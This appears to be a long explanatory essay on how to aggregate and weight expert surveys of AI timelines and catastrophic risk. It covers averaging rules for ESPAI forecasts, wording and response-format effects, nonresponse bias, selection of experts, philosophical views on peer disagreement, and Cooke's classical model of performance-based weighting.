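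$$f(t)=\frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years after the survey, and the denominator makes the total probability 1. The area under this curve up to $t$ is $F_i(t)$, respondent $i$'s probability that the event happens within $t$ years. The researchers then averaged these cumulative curves at every year:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

This amounts to a separate linear pool for each year. The headline date is the year in which $\bar F$ reaches 50%.

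An analyst could instead take the median of the experts' curves at each year, or the median year at each probability. Both rules give the same result. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of ESPAI's 2023 data for AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) suspected that this was a theorem but had no proof. The proof is short when the number of experts is odd. The median probability for a year is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the experts' curves have reached 50% by that year. This is also exactly when the median of the years in which the curves reach 50% is that year or earlier. The same argument works for any other probability.

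For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues took the medians of the fitted shape and scale parameters separately, then drew the curve with those two values.

Suppose three experts give the answers in the first three rows below, in years from now. Their answers fit gamma distributions almost exactly.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla ($k=1$, $\theta=20$) | 2 | 14 | 46 |
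| David ($k=2$, $\theta=50$) | 27 | 84 | 194 |
| Emma ($k=4$, $\theta=5$) | 9 | 18 | 33 |
| Mean of the curves | 6 | 24 | 122 |
| Median of the curves | 9 | 18 | 46 |
| Median of the parameters | 11 | 34 | 78 |
| Mean of the years | 12 | 39 | 91 |

The four rules put the 50% year from 18 to 39 years away. The mean of the curves gives 24 years because by then Carla's probability is about 70%, Emma's 71% and David's 8%, which average to roughly 50%. The median is Emma's year at the 50% level and Carla's at the 90% level, and it would not change if David said a thousand years.

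The median of the parameters combines David's shape with Carla's scale, so its curve resembles no expert's view. It also depends on how the analyst writes the distribution. A gamma distribution has a mean of $k\theta$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}\,\theta$, which describe it as well as its shape and scale do. For the three experts, the means are 20, 100 and 20 years, and the standard deviations are 20, 71 and 10. The medians of these are 20 and 20, which give Carla's curve, so the 50% year moves from 34 to 14 even though no expert has changed their forecast. This dependence on how the distribution is written is a good reason to avoid the rule.

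Averaging the years fails for the more practical reason that some respondents give enormous numbers. When AI Impacts asked ESPAI respondents in 2023 how long it would take until machines could do every occupation, the mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

The geometric mean of odds has the same problem here as with the XPT's zeros, because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried replacing the extreme values, and found that the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean when he treated every probability below 10% as 10% and every one above 90% as 90%. Doing so discards a lot of information, especially since half the respondents had explicitly named the years in which their probability would be 10% and 90%.

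### How far the rule moves the date

A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's three answers exactly but usually not the third. Adamczewski found that the original fitting method often matched two points and ignored the third. One respondent put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. By his informal estimate, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. When he used flexible curves that pass through all three points instead, the aggregate hardly changed.

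Switching from the mean to the median matters more, but mostly at the ends of the curve. When he used the median and the flexible curves together, the 50% years for tasks and for occupations were very similar to the original ones. The 20% and 80% years can change a lot, because the median starts out below the mean and later overtakes it, as it does in the example with Carla, David and Emma. His figures for the 2023 data were:

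| Question and rule | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 follows from the averaging rule and is not an error. A mean curve cannot reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents still give a probability near zero, however certain the rest are. On occupations, forecasts for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. The mean's 80% year therefore mainly reflects how long the most sceptical respondents keep giving low probabilities. They don't affect the median once the majority is confident, so the median always gives a narrower range of dates.

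Adamczewski preferred the median, but he had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same answer for years and for probabilities. An official who only wants the 50% year can use either the median or the mean. If she wants to know how soon she might need to be ready, the relevant part of the curve is the early part, where the mean gives more influence to the minority who expect rapid progress.

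His other, more important recommendation is to show how much the respondents disagree. For the two questions together, the middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%. Earlier charts had shown a 95% confidence interval around the mean curve. A casual reader could mistake that narrow band for the range of expert opinion, but it only shows how precisely the survey measured the mean.

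### Tasks and occupations

The two questions in that table are nearly the same. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, since an occupation consists of tasks. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because some tasks are not part of any occupation. Yet Grace and colleagues reported 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. (Adamczewski's rerun gives 2110 for occupations.) The 2016 and 2022 rounds also had gaps of more than sixty years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 2042 and 2098 for the December 2024 round.

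The researchers do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. Different respondents answered each question, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so a difference between the groups is an unlikely explanation. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that machines would struggle with may well lead respondents to give a later date for all jobs.

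Respondents may also think an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as deciding which task to do next. But AI Impacts' definition counts that decision as a task, so this would explain how people misread the question more than it would justify the gap.

A third estimate comes from asking respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance in a single area. This is close to the 24 years implied by the question about tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations. It only weakly supports the earlier date, because the calculation assumes a constant rate of progress and human-level performance may be much easier to reach in one area than in all of them.

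Articles that cite the survey rarely give both dates. Adamczewski checked 20 that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, one gave both, and 13 gave neither. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap but misdescribes the earlier date as a forecast of machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than ESPAI's, and it would make a large gap unsurprising.

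Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight and combined them into one curve. He advises against reducing that curve to its 50% year, 2073, and prefers to give the 20% and 80% years, 2048 and 2103. He argues that people will remember a single headline result whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two results lets readers choose the one they like. This is reasonable advice on communication, but the combined curve is hard to interpret. If the question about occupations misleads people, the best estimate of the 50% year is close to 2047, and if the other question does, it is much later than 2073. Averaging the answers makes sense only if the two errors are about equal in size and opposite in direction, which nobody has shown. Adamczewski acknowledges that expert opinion on this question could be called undefined or unstable.

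### Answer formats

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities, even when the event is the same. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents three probabilities and asks for the years, and gives the other half three years and asks for the probabilities. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years.

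The difference also appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting, so the aggregation rule did not cause it. The median respondent in the first group said 20 years for a 50% chance. The median respondent in the second gave a probability of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Answers about individual jobs differed in the same way. For retail salespeople, the median answer in the second group was a 50% chance by 2043, which was later than about 85% of the answers in the first.

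The effect can be far larger when probabilities are small. Commentators on the XPT describe a related survey in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was reportedly 5% among those who answered as a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million among those who completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing the probabilities of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning. The second median is about 750,000 times smaller.

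The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so this comparison cannot show which mattered more. Both could plausibly have an effect. People who think in whole percentages have few ways to express a chance of one in a million, and a list of very rare events may suggest that the answer should be very small. One researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute regards the result as a problem of measuring low probabilities, which is different from an effect of wording. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, but an official who has only one of the two medians is badly misled either way.

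It is unclear how much of this applies to experts, who are more used to probabilities. One critic noted that the XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and suggested that the domain experts, whose median was about 3%, had stayed close to these estimates. But the superforecasters had the same material and arrived at 0.38%, so the list cannot have had the same effect on everyone.

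### A share of votes reported as a probability

A summary of survey answers can also mislead even when respondents understood the question. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked respondents what percentage of LEAP's panellists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute reported that the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked about the share of panellists.

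These are different quantities. Farid might be certain that the panel will be divided in 2030 and that 23% of it will choose "rapid". Gita might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist chooses "rapid", and that otherwise none will. Both can answer 23%. Gita could also reasonably answer 0%, the share she considers most likely, because the question does not specify whether to give the expected share or the most likely one.

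One of the report's authors, speaking for himself rather than the institute, defended the design. He argued that the panel's vote in 2030 will let the institute reward accurate answers to a question that otherwise has no clear resolution. He also defended reading the answers as probabilities that a scenario will be the best match. That reading is correct if respondents expect the panel to be nearly unanimous and report the average share of the vote they expect the scenario to receive. Near-unanimity seems unlikely, because he said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while critics found it very ambitious. The slow scenario included AI systems that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee.

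The critics also objected that there was no option for progress slower than the slow scenario. The author replied that "best matching" covers such cases and agreed that the report should include those words. The institute later reworded both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

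The correction matters to the official because she needs a probability of rapid progress to combine LEAP's estimates of catastrophe by 2100 under slow and rapid progress. If she uses 23%, her combined estimate is 3.8%, but if the experts' real probability is 5%, it should be 2.4%.

The same scenarios have since appeared in a survey of economists, AI specialists and superforecasters in which the institute took part. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the economists assigned a 47% probability to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. The article does not include the question the economists were asked, so readers cannot tell whether these figures are probabilities or expected shares of a vote.

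### Why weights do not help

Suppose a question's wording makes every expert double the wait she would otherwise have given. Each curve $F_i(t)$ then becomes $F_i(t/2)$. If the analyst gives expert $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, the aggregate is

$$\sum_{i} w_i\,F_i(t/2)=\bar F_w(t/2)$$

where $\bar F_w$ is the weighted aggregate she would have obtained without the error. It reaches 50% after exactly twice as many years, whatever the weights are. The median doubles as well. Giving all the weight to the best forecaster does not help, because her answer has doubled too.

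Surveying more people does not remove the effect of wording either. ESPAI had nearly four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, which narrowed the confidence interval around the mean curve. A larger sample reduces random differences between groups of respondents, so it measures more precisely how researchers answer the question as worded.

Weighting experts could help if some were less sensitive to wording and the analyst knew which ones. Analysts cannot identify them from ESPAI, because AI Impacts gave each participant the same answer format throughout to avoid confusion. A survey could ask some respondents the question in both forms and show them any contradiction. Someone who had said 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations would then have to revise one of the dates or explain the difference. This would take more of each respondent's time, but it would correct the error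 before anybody combined the answers.

Comparisons over time are safer if the wording stays the same. Between 2023 and 2024, ESPAI's date moved five years earlier for tasks and 18 years earlier for occupations. The gap between the two dates shrank, but in both rounds the wait from the survey year was about four times as long for occupations as for tasks. If the effect of the wording is roughly a constant multiple, it cancels out when the official compares rounds. She can then be fairly confident that researchers expect these capabilities sooner than they did a year earlier, even though she cannot tell whether they expect them in the 2040s or the 2090s.

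## Deciding whose judgements count

An equal-weight median gives equal weight only to the people who answered. Suppose the official lists everyone who might have something useful to say about AI risk, including economists, military planners and safety engineers from other industries. A survey with $n$ respondents gives each of them a weight of $1/n$ and everyone else on her list a weight of zero. Most of the people with zero weight were never invited, and the rest ignored the invitation. The official can take the median without ranking the respondents, but she still relies on the organisers' judgement of who was worth asking.

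### Entry rules

| Survey | Who could take part | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Researchers who published in 2023 at any of six leading AI venues | 1,580 |
| LEAP, 2025 | Prominent experts whom the organisers picked from four groups | 339 |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | People invited to a meeting of leaders in existential risk | 59 |

ESPAI's rule is the easiest to check, because nobody at AI Impacts has to decide whether a particular person is wise. It measures the ability to publish AI research, so it gives a doctoral student with one accepted paper the same weight as the founder of a field and excludes a nuclear security specialist who has no such paper. The exact list of venues seems to matter little. When AI Impacts went from two venues to six in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to the others. But all six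 attract people who chose a career in AI, and someone who doubted the field's prospects would probably have studied something else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

LEAP chose its experts for their prominence. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They recruited highly cited computer scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential people at policy organisations. The panel should therefore give the official a good idea of what she would hear if she consulted such experts herself, though prominent people are not necessarily accurate. In the first three waves, the four groups' forecasts differed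 little, so a panel of economists alone would have given her similar medians. However, those waves were mostly about capabilities and adoption, and the groups could still disagree about extinction even if they agree on how much electricity AI will use.

The summit's organisers chose people who already worked on existential risk, and commenters on the published results objected. One complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, recommended essays by central proponents of those ideas, and then polled the attendees. He guessed that the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking in the field. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Another commenter pointed out that the selection affects forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive as well as estimates of risk, because someone who thinks it is a century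 away has little reason to become a leader in AI safety.

Formal credentials do not necessarily avoid this problem. The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* admitted people who had worked on AI risk for at least two years or had produced at least three substantive works. Nearly all of its 272 experts met the first condition. Someone who considers the risks negligible is unlikely to spend two years working on them, so this condition is probably not a neutral test of experience.

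Self-selected audiences can be even further from the researchers' view. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who attended a discussion at Harvard answered a question adapted from ESPAI's. Before the event, their median was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5% in 2023. The change in wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

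### The people who did not answer

For its December 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580 in the table, as Portfolio reports. The median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, but it could have been different if everyone had answered.

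With nine-tenths of the answers missing, the median for the whole group could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on what the non-respondents would have said. To narrow that range, the official has to assume something about how strongly people's opinions affected their decision to take part.

Let $s$ be the share of respondents whose answer is at or above some threshold, and suppose people with such views were $r$ times as likely to respond as everyone else. Each high answer then represents fewer people than each low one, by a factor of $r$, and the share in the whole group is

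$$\pi = \frac{s}{s + r(1-s)}$$

Over all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The table applies the formula to each threshold separately:

| How likely people at or above the threshold were to respond, compared with the rest | Share of the whole group giving at least 10% | Share giving at least 25% |
|---|---|---|
| One-third as likely | 76% | 51% |
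| Half as likely | 68% | 41% |
| Equally likely | 51% | 26% |
| Twice as likely | 34% | 15% |
| Three times as likely | 26% | 10% |

The true median is at least 10% if the middle column shows 50% or more. This fails if the more worried researchers were just 4% more likely to respond. The true median would be 25% or more only if the less worried researchers were almost three times as likely to respond. One commentator on the 2023 results doubted that opinions about risk could make even a twofold difference to response rates, since the invitation presented the survey as being about progress in AI.

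#### AI Impacts' checks

The organisers have looked for participation bias, mainly in the 2023 data. AI Impacts reports that they reached 18,459 working addresses that year and that 15% of the recipients responded. Its *FAQ* compares this rate with that of a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which had a 4% response rate.

They argue first that most people who declined could not have known the survey would ask about risk. The invitation did not mention it, and extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had all been the least concerned, the median would still have been 5%. This calculation leaves out people who never started the survey, and they are the larger part of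 the problem.

A better check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" also had a median of 5%. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have taken part because it alarmed them, so alarmed volunteers do not explain the 5% figure. Only about 10% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest.

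The check does less to rule out the opposite bias, in which researchers stay away because they find the subject silly. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, which would be 8.5% of everyone invited in 2023. If all of them would have answered 0%, the true 2023 median would have been the answer at about the respondents' 45th percentile, which was still 5%. In 2024 the same assumption would push the median below 10%, because 49% of respondents answered less than that.

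The official can therefore be fairly confident that the typical AI author does not consider the risk negligible. She should be less confident that the median doubled between 2023 and 2024, because respondents tend to give round numbers, and a small change in who answers can move the median from one round number to the next.

#### Missing company researchers

Portfolio reports that the ESPAI team thinks its survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. This might bias the results towards scepticism about rapid progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

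But a small group has little influence on an equal-weight median, however unusual its views. Suppose AI Impacts had reached another hundred company researchers and every one of them had put the risk at 25% or more. The share of answers at or above 25% would have risen from 26% to 31%, and the median would still have been well below 25%. Raising the median to 25% would take about 715 such researchers, nearly half as many as the number of people who answered the question. The missing researchers matter a lot only if the official thinks one of them should count for more than one academic.

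### Does knowing the subject change the answer?

A common proposal is to give more weight to people who know the arguments about AI safety. Severin Field tested how familiar AI experts are with those arguments.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that most of its survey respondents knew little about several of the central ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

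Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. One was scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Another was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Most respondents (63%) said they had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, and 21% said they knew the idea fairly well or well.

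The respondents least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. The relationship was not strong. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

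Part of the pattern may reflect who works in AI safety. Suppose the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample all knew about scalable oversight, and none of them thought AI systems could always be turned off. If the other 15 or so respondents who knew the idea had agreed with the statement as often as those who did not, agreement among everyone who knew it would still have been about 25%, compared with 41% among those who did not. That difference is more than half of the gap Field found, and it would exist even if familiarity had no effect on anyone outside the safety field.

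#### Two explanations

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. On this reading, a researcher who has never come across the argument for instrumental convergence has no reason to expect an AI system to resist being turned off, and she would worry more if she read it. The official should then discount her low estimate because it leaves out relevant evidence.

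Alternatively, concern about AI may lead to familiarity with the safety literature. Researchers who already find AI alarming may be more likely to read that literature than those who find the risk far-fetched. Giving extra weight to people who know the literature would then give extra weight to people who were already worried.

Field's survey included an experiment that could in principle separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. If ignorance keeps concern low, the warnings should have raised it. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had caused this. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, and nobody can learn a field from an extract that takes less than five minutes to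 read. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against the first explanation.

ESPAI's 2023 results fit less well with the idea that ignorance strongly lowers people's estimates, because respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines did not have a lower median than everyone else. Some of Field's sceptics had also clearly understood what they read and rejected it. One objected that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and that the same method would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. A randomised trial of a full course, with the same people answering before and after, would be far better evidence than any of this.

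### Specialists and employees

Safety specialists, too, may have held their views before they entered the field. A person who concludes that AI could kill everyone has a good reason to work on preventing it, whether or not the conclusion is correct. Specialists' high estimates are therefore partly a result of who enters the profession, and would be high even if years of study changed nobody's mind. The estimates could still be right. Most people who study earthquakes think earthquakes are dangerous, and that is not a good reason to discount their judgement.

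Specialists may also share their mistakes. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the nonprofits that worry most about existential risk as a small world, in which two of the best-known voices are married to each other. If every expert's error has the same variance, and any two experts' errors have correlation $\rho$, the mean of $n$ answers is only as accurate as the mean of

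$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.3, the 59 people at the summit would be worth about 3.2 independent experts. ESPAI's 1,580 researchers would be worth 3.3 if their errors were equally correlated, so a larger survey of similar people is hardly any better. The official would gain more from a second group whose mistakes are different.

The usual worry about company employees is that money biases their judgement. According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. But it is unclear which way the official should correct for this. An employee might play down the risk to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it because a technology powerful enough to end the world may attract investors. Employment also selects for opinions, as specialism does. Phuong's colleague Neel Nanda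 says he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the risks. Someone equally worried but with less faith in the work may already have left.

Some evidence suggests that discounting the forecasts of people at AI companies because of their interests would have been a mistake on one kind of question, the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about its speed, while AI experts expected too little and superforecasters even less. But the comparison covers a single period of rapid progress, so it favours anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress. A chief executive who forecasts capabilities well may also still misjudge the risk of catastrophe.

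Employees also see things the public cannot. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November 2026 METR reported that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report. An official who excludes the company's staff because of their financial interest also excludes people who know things most other experts cannot check. She could instead keep their answers and report them separately, so readers can see whether they differ from everyone else's.

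### What philosophers say about disagreement

Suppose Hugo, a safety researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40%, advises the official to exclude respondents who "do not understand alignment". Most of the people he would exclude put the risk at 1% or less. Philosophers have written about when someone may discount a person who disagrees with them, but mostly about disagreements between epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to be right about the question.

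David Christensen's standard example, in *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News* (2007), is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out what everyone owes, and one gets \$43 while the other gets \$45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer, and about as confident in their friend's. Thomas Kelly had argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that a person who has reasoned correctly from the evidence may stand firm, since the other person's mistake is no reason to change a sound conclusion. Kelly may be right about the friend who did the sum correctly, but the official cannot use his advice because she cannot tell which expert has reasoned correctly.

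#### The equal-weight view

Adam Elga states the equal-weight view most precisely in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). When you learn that someone disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal the one you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement of this kind. If the other person is your peer, that probability is one half.

His main argument is that the alternative lets people rate themselves above their equals. You and an equally good judge might watch a hundred close horse races and often disagree about the winner. If you favoured your own verdict each time, you would conclude that you had won most of the disputes and were therefore the better judge, without ever having seen a photograph of a finish. Hugo would be doing something similar if he treated every low answer as a sign of incompetence.

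Despite its name, the view allows unequal weights. If Hugo had good reason to expect, before seeing any answers, that he would be right in 80% of disagreements with people who fail a test on alignment, he could give his own estimate a weight of 0.8. Combining his 40% with the 1% given by a respondent who failed would then produce about 32%, compared with 20.5% under equal weights. Excluding her would keep the figure at 40%, which makes sense only if he expected her answer to be worthless. Field's correlations are far too weak to justify that expectation.

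#### Independent grounds

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen adds a restriction on the reasons Hugo may use. To judge how reliable an opponent is, you should set aside the reasoning that led you to your side of the dispute. The friend whose answer is \$43 may discount the other answer because the other friend has had four glasses of wine, but not on the grounds that \$43 is correct.

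A test of understanding can break this rule without anyone noticing. Suppose Hugo marks respondents down for agreeing that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI system. The two sides disagree about that claim, so his test partly measures who agrees with him. Asking respondents to explain the argument for instrumental convergence would be better, since a sceptic can explain it accurately and still reject it.

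Even that test assumes that instrumental convergence matters. Few astronomers could define a trine, the astrological term for a 120-degree angle between two planets, but that does not make them worse judges of whether horoscopes work. A sceptic may think of the concept in the same way. She could also propose a test of technical knowledge, arguing that people who do not understand how AI systems work should not be estimating what they will do. In Field's survey, 41% of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning, and the most concerned were slightly less familiar with technical concepts of this kind.

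The choice of test can decide the result. In the earlier panel of seven, whose answers run from 0.1% to 80%, the median rises from 5% to 20% if the three members with the lowest answers fail Hugo's test and are excluded. If the three with the highest answers fail the sceptic's test instead, the median drops to 1.25%. Each side could describe its median as the view of the people who understand the subject, though the two differ by a factor of 16.

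If the official wants to use a test, she should get both sides to agree on its content before anyone sees which respondents it would remove. She should apply it to people with high estimates too, and publish the median with and without it.

#### Disputes that are tangled together

Elga thought his own view has less force in messy disputes. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible and about many connected questions, such as what makes someone a person and whether human beings have souls. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the connected questions, so she has no reason to consider Beth equally likely to be right. If Ann sets aside her views on those questions too, Elga doubts that she has any definite opinion left about how reliable Beth is.

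Disagreement about AI risk looks much more like disagreement about abortion than disagreement about a restaurant bill. Field found that his respondents' beliefs clustered. People who expected AI systems to remain tools also tended to think that the systems could be turned off and that their dangers were exaggerated. Those who expected systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to take catastrophic risks seriously. Hugo thinks the sceptics are wrong about nearly all of this, so on Elga's argument he need not treat them as peers.

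This argument is the strongest philosophical support Hugo can find, but it supports the sceptics equally well. They think he is wrong about the same cluster of questions, so they need not treat him as a peer either. The argument also justifies discounting other people's judgements only for those who already hold a view on these questions. The official has no settled view about whether AI systems will develop drives of their own, so she cannot discount anybody for getting it wrong. If she adopts Hugo's rule, she accepts his answers to the connected questions, and she should be able to defend them herself.

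If she follows Christensen's restriction and sets aside everything in dispute, she may have little left with which to compare the two groups. Having no idea which group is more reliable is different from having good reason to think they are equally reliable. Equal weights are a natural choice in both cases, but when she has no idea, they are only a default, and she should abandon them as soon as she learns something relevant. She can check the answers to some of the connected questions, such as whether AI systems in tests try to avoid being turned off. If one group had predicted those answers better, she would have a reason to favour it that does not depend on already agreeing with it about catastrophe.

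## Weighting experts by their answers to questions with known outcomes

The official could avoid some of these disputes by testing the experts on questions whose answers she knows or will soon know. She could then give more weight to those who do well, without first deciding who is right about alignment. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues introduced in 1988. Analysts have since applied it to ice sheets, invasive carp and the volcano on Montserrat, among many other subjects. In tests on past studies, its weights have usually performed better than equal weights, mainly because they produced narrower ranges, though calibration was somewhat worse.

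### From seed questions to weights

The analyst starts with seed questions, which ask for quantities from the experts' own field. For example, the analyst might ask a panel on AI what percentage of American firms will report using AI in the next Census Bureau survey. Each expert answers with a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile. An expert who answers 15%, 20% and 28% thinks there is a 5% chance that the figure will be below 15%, a 50% chance below 20% and a 95% chance below 28%. Experts can do well without knowing the answers, as long as their ranges are the right width.

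Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer seed questions that ask experts to predict something in their own field that will become known soon after the survey. They accept questions based on existing but unpublished data from the same field, and regard past facts from a neighbouring field as a last resort. They recommend at least 15 seed questions, whereas Cooke originally recommended eight to ten. They also argue that seed questions should have the same format as the questions the analyst cares about, because people who are good at one kind of estimate may be bad at another.

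#### The calibration score

An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the outcomes will fall below her 5% quantile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between her median and her 95% quantile, and 5% above that. Suppose Ivy and her colleague Jack each answer ten seed questions, with these results:

| | Below the 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile |
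|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a calibrated expert | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Ivy | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Jack | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Six outcomes fell outside Jack's 90% ranges, when there should have been about one. He is overconfident.

To measure how far an expert's results are from the expected ones, let $s_k$ be the share of outcomes in interval $k$, $p_k$ the expected share and $N$ the number of seeds. The analyst calculates

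$$D = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The sum is the relative entropy of the observed shares with respect to the expected ones. It is zero if they match exactly and grows as they move apart. An empty interval adds nothing, so Ivy's sum has three terms:

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.45}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.45}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05}\approx 0.075$$

Multiplying by 20 gives $D \approx 1.5$. For Jack, $D$ is about 15.

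The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $D$ at least this large by chance. With many seeds, $D$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives 0.68 for Ivy and 0.0018 for Jack. (Hanea and Nane put the score for an expert with Jack's results at around one in a hundred, but their formula gives 0.0018.) The approximation is poor with only ten seeds, so small differences between scores mean little.

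#### The information score

Ivy could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they would be useless to the official. The model therefore also rewards experts for concentrating their probability. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the outcome, then extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the share of this range that an expert's interval $k$ takes up, her information score for the question is

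$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

Her overall score is the average over the seeds. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. In Hanea and Nane's examples, which use a range from 0 to 100, an expert who says 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who says 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14. A third expert, who says 15, 17 and 75, scores 1.15 despite her wide interval, because she puts 45% of her probability between 15 and 17.

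#### The product and the cut-off

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Suppose Ivy's information score is 0.8 and Jack's is 2.0. Her product is about 0.55 and his is about 0.0036, so she gets 99.3% of the weight. The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions, called a linear pool, which is almost exactly Ivy's distribution.

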